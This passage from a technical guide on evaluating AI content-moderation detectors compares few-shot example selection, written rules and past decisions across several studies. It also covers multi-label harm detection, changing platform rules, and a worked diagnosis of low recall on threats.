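| Random | 75.7% | 32.1% | 70.5% |
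| Most similar wording | 74.7% | 25.6% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive choice | 77.7% | 22.6% | 76.8% |

The adaptive method starts with examples about the same target group. It switches to examples with similar wording if the first set matches the new tweet poorly and the model's reasoning seems to depend on a phrase of one to three words. Compared with random examples, the method raised recall by only 2 points but lowered the false-alarm rate by almost 10, so it mostly helped Qwen recognize harmless tweets.

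All the examples came from the same dataset as the test tweets, so Qwen may have learned the annotators' habits from them. Kim and Lee didn't test whether the gain holds on other datasets. The method also requires a stock of labelled examples and extra processing to identify the target group.

#### Written rules or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues compared detailed written rules with examples of past moderation decisions. The prompts with examples contained ten typical posts for each harm category and ten safe posts. The table gives results for random Bluesky posts, in percent.

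| Model | Rules: recall | Rules: precision | Rules: F1 | Examples: recall | Examples: precision | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67 | 55 | 60 | 67 | 53 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 | 67 | 42 | 52 | 92 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58 | 31 | 41 | 88 | 27 | 42 |

Although the F1 scores were similar, examples greatly raised recall for Gemma and GPT, so both models missed much less harmful content. They also raised more false alarms. Gemma flagged about 5% of harmless posts with examples, up from about 2.6% without them. The random sample had so few harmful posts that the exact size of the recall gain is uncertain, but both models also caught more harm with examples on the posts that resembled moderated ones, where harm was far more common.

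Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with examples than with the full written policy, and labelling the whole benchmark with examples cost 2.7 times more for Gemini and 32 times more for GPT. Most teams are better off starting with written rules and using examples only for categories where models still miss too much harmful content.

Choosing the most similar past posts as examples made results worse in this test but helped in Kim and Lee's, possibly because the pools of examples differed. Majumdar and colleagues drew only from moderated content, so a harmless post about a sensitive subject was shown with many similar posts that were harmful. Kim and Lee's pool contained both hateful and harmless tweets.

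*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested whether showing a detector similar examples improves its detection or only makes it flag more content. It used Jev and Laya, two models that return choices or probabilities instead of written answers, and gave each model the five labelled posts most similar to the one being judged. The table shows AUROC without the examples, then with them. The version of ModerationBench used in the test replaced images with written descriptions.

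| Dataset | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| OLID | 0.789 → 0.816 | 0.800 → 0.702 |
| HateXplain | 0.749 → 0.755 | 0.604 → 0.515 |
| ModerationBench | 0.902 → 0.940 | 0.658 → 0.723 |

With the examples, Jev became better at separating harmful from harmless posts on all three datasets, though only slightly on HateXplain. Laya became worse at this on two of them. Its F1 on HateXplain still rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, because it flagged many more posts. A team looking only at F1 would have concluded that the examples helped.

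Past decisions also helped Jev choose the correct rule, but they did not help it catch more violations. On HateModerate, a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy with 41 rules, adding similar past cases to the full set of rules raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.4% to 51.6%. Recall for violations of any kind fell slightly, from 98.2% to 96.5%.

### Several harms at once

When a post both threatens someone and insults their religion, a detector may report only the insult. *GMP* tests this with 1,400 texts. Of the 980 unsafe ones, 81% have at least two harm labels. The researchers made some of these multi-label texts by having a language model merge simpler ones, so they may not be typical of real posts.

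Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro F1, which pools all the labels, but 0.54 on macro F1, which here weights the 12 harm categories equally. The researchers conclude that models find common harms and overlook rare ones. But rarity alone could produce much of this gap. The test has 575 insult labels and only 34 for drug abuse. A detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate in both categories would have an F1 of about 0.87 on insults and 0.61 on drug abuse.

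*Coverage*, the average share of an unsafe text's labels that a model finds, is more direct evidence of missed harms. DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of the highest coverage scores mentioned in the paper, 86%, but still missed an average of 14% of a text's labels. It was one of three models that labelled the benchmark, which may have raised its score.

More reasoning didn't help. With DeepSeek's "thinking" mode on, coverage fell to 63% and the average response time rose from 10 to 70 seconds. For GLM-4.5, coverage fell from 85% to 79%. Adding two worked examples made almost no difference on average across six models. All these models are now old, so a team should repeat the comparison with its own detector before ruling out reasoning.

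A model can still flag harmful text when it gets the category wrong. Machlovi and colleagues found that when GGuard failed to name the exact type of harm, it almost always chose a related one and still called the text unsafe. The error matters mainly when threats go to dedicated reviewers. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about threats may help, but it requires another model call for every post.

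### When the rules change

*GMP* also tests whether models follow unusual rules, using 2,000 texts and four settings. The rules for shopping reviews forbid insults in general, for example, while those for esports chat allow many insults but forbid hate based on religion. A model that has learned to treat every insult as harmful will wrongly flag allowed insults in the esports chat.

GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews and 0.51 on esports chat. The researchers suggest that it reacted to offensive words instead of applying the rules. That is plausible, but the rules also change how many texts count as harmful. The dataset has 591 general insults, all apparently forbidden in shopping reviews, while fewer than 500 texts seem to break the esports rules, judging by the published label counts. Precision would therefore fall even if GPT-4.1 applied both sets of rules equally well.

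A better check is to give the detector the same text under a rule that forbids it and a rule that allows it, as Zhang and colleagues did with pairs of criteria. If the verdict doesn't change, the detector isn't applying the rule. In *GMP*, giving models two worked examples raised average F1 on the changing rules by about 3 points, and web search raised it by 2 points for Kimi K2, the only model tested with it. Both add cost to every request.

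Another option is to have the detector label which harms a text contains and who they target, and let ordinary software apply the platform's rules. A policy change would then require no new training. But the software can't correct a missed label, so this works only if the detector reliably finds each harm.

### A worked diagnosis: low recall on threats

Suppose a test has 100 explicit threats, an implicit version of each, and 200 harmless messages that resemble threats. Reviewers have confirmed the labels. A detector catches 104 of the 200 threats, a recall of 52%, and flags 2% of the harmless messages.

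The tester makes three checks:

1. **Threshold:** Lower it until the detector flags 8% of the harmless messages.
2. **Policy coverage:** Return to the original false-alarm rate of 2%, add a clear definition of threats to the policy, and test again.
3. **Wording:** Compare recall on the explicit and implicit versions in each test.

The table shows three invented sets of results. Each pair of figures gives the number of threats caught out of 100 explicit ones, then out of 100 implicit ones.

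| Likely cause | Original settings | Lower threshold | Definition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too strict | 60 / 44 | 92 / 84 | 62 / 45 |
| Missing policy coverage | 55 / 49 | 60 / 53 | 93 / 85 |
| Implicit wording | 94 / 10 | 95 / 17 | 95 / 14 |

All three detectors start with the same recall. In the first row, the scores already separate most threats from harmless messages, so lowering the threshold works. In the second, the detector recognizes threats once its policy describes them. In the third, the detector already catches almost all explicit threats, so the ones it misses are mostly implicit, and neither change helps much with those.

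If explicit threats remain hard to detect after both changes, the category may be missing from the detector's training data. The tester can give the same policy to a general-purpose model, as Majumdar and colleagues did with Llama 4 Scout. If that model detects the threats at a similar false-alarm rate, replacing or retraining the detector is more promising than rewriting the policy again.

Real results are often mixed. Suppose the detector originally catches 72 explicit and 32 implicit threats, and adding the definition raises them to 95 and 44. Recall rises from 52% to about 70%, so the missing definition was part of the problem. Of the 61 threats it still misses, 56 are implicit. Lowering the threshold to allow 8% false alarms then catches only 7 more threats and flags 12 more harmless messages, which is a poor trade-off on a platform where threats are rare.

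The team should keep the new definition and the original false-alarm limit, and work on implicitly worded threats next. It could train the detector on matched harmful and harmless messages, or include such examples in the prompt. If any missed threats depend on earlier messages, the detector will need those messages too. The final test should use threats from a different source, with the threshold reset to give the same false-alarm rate.
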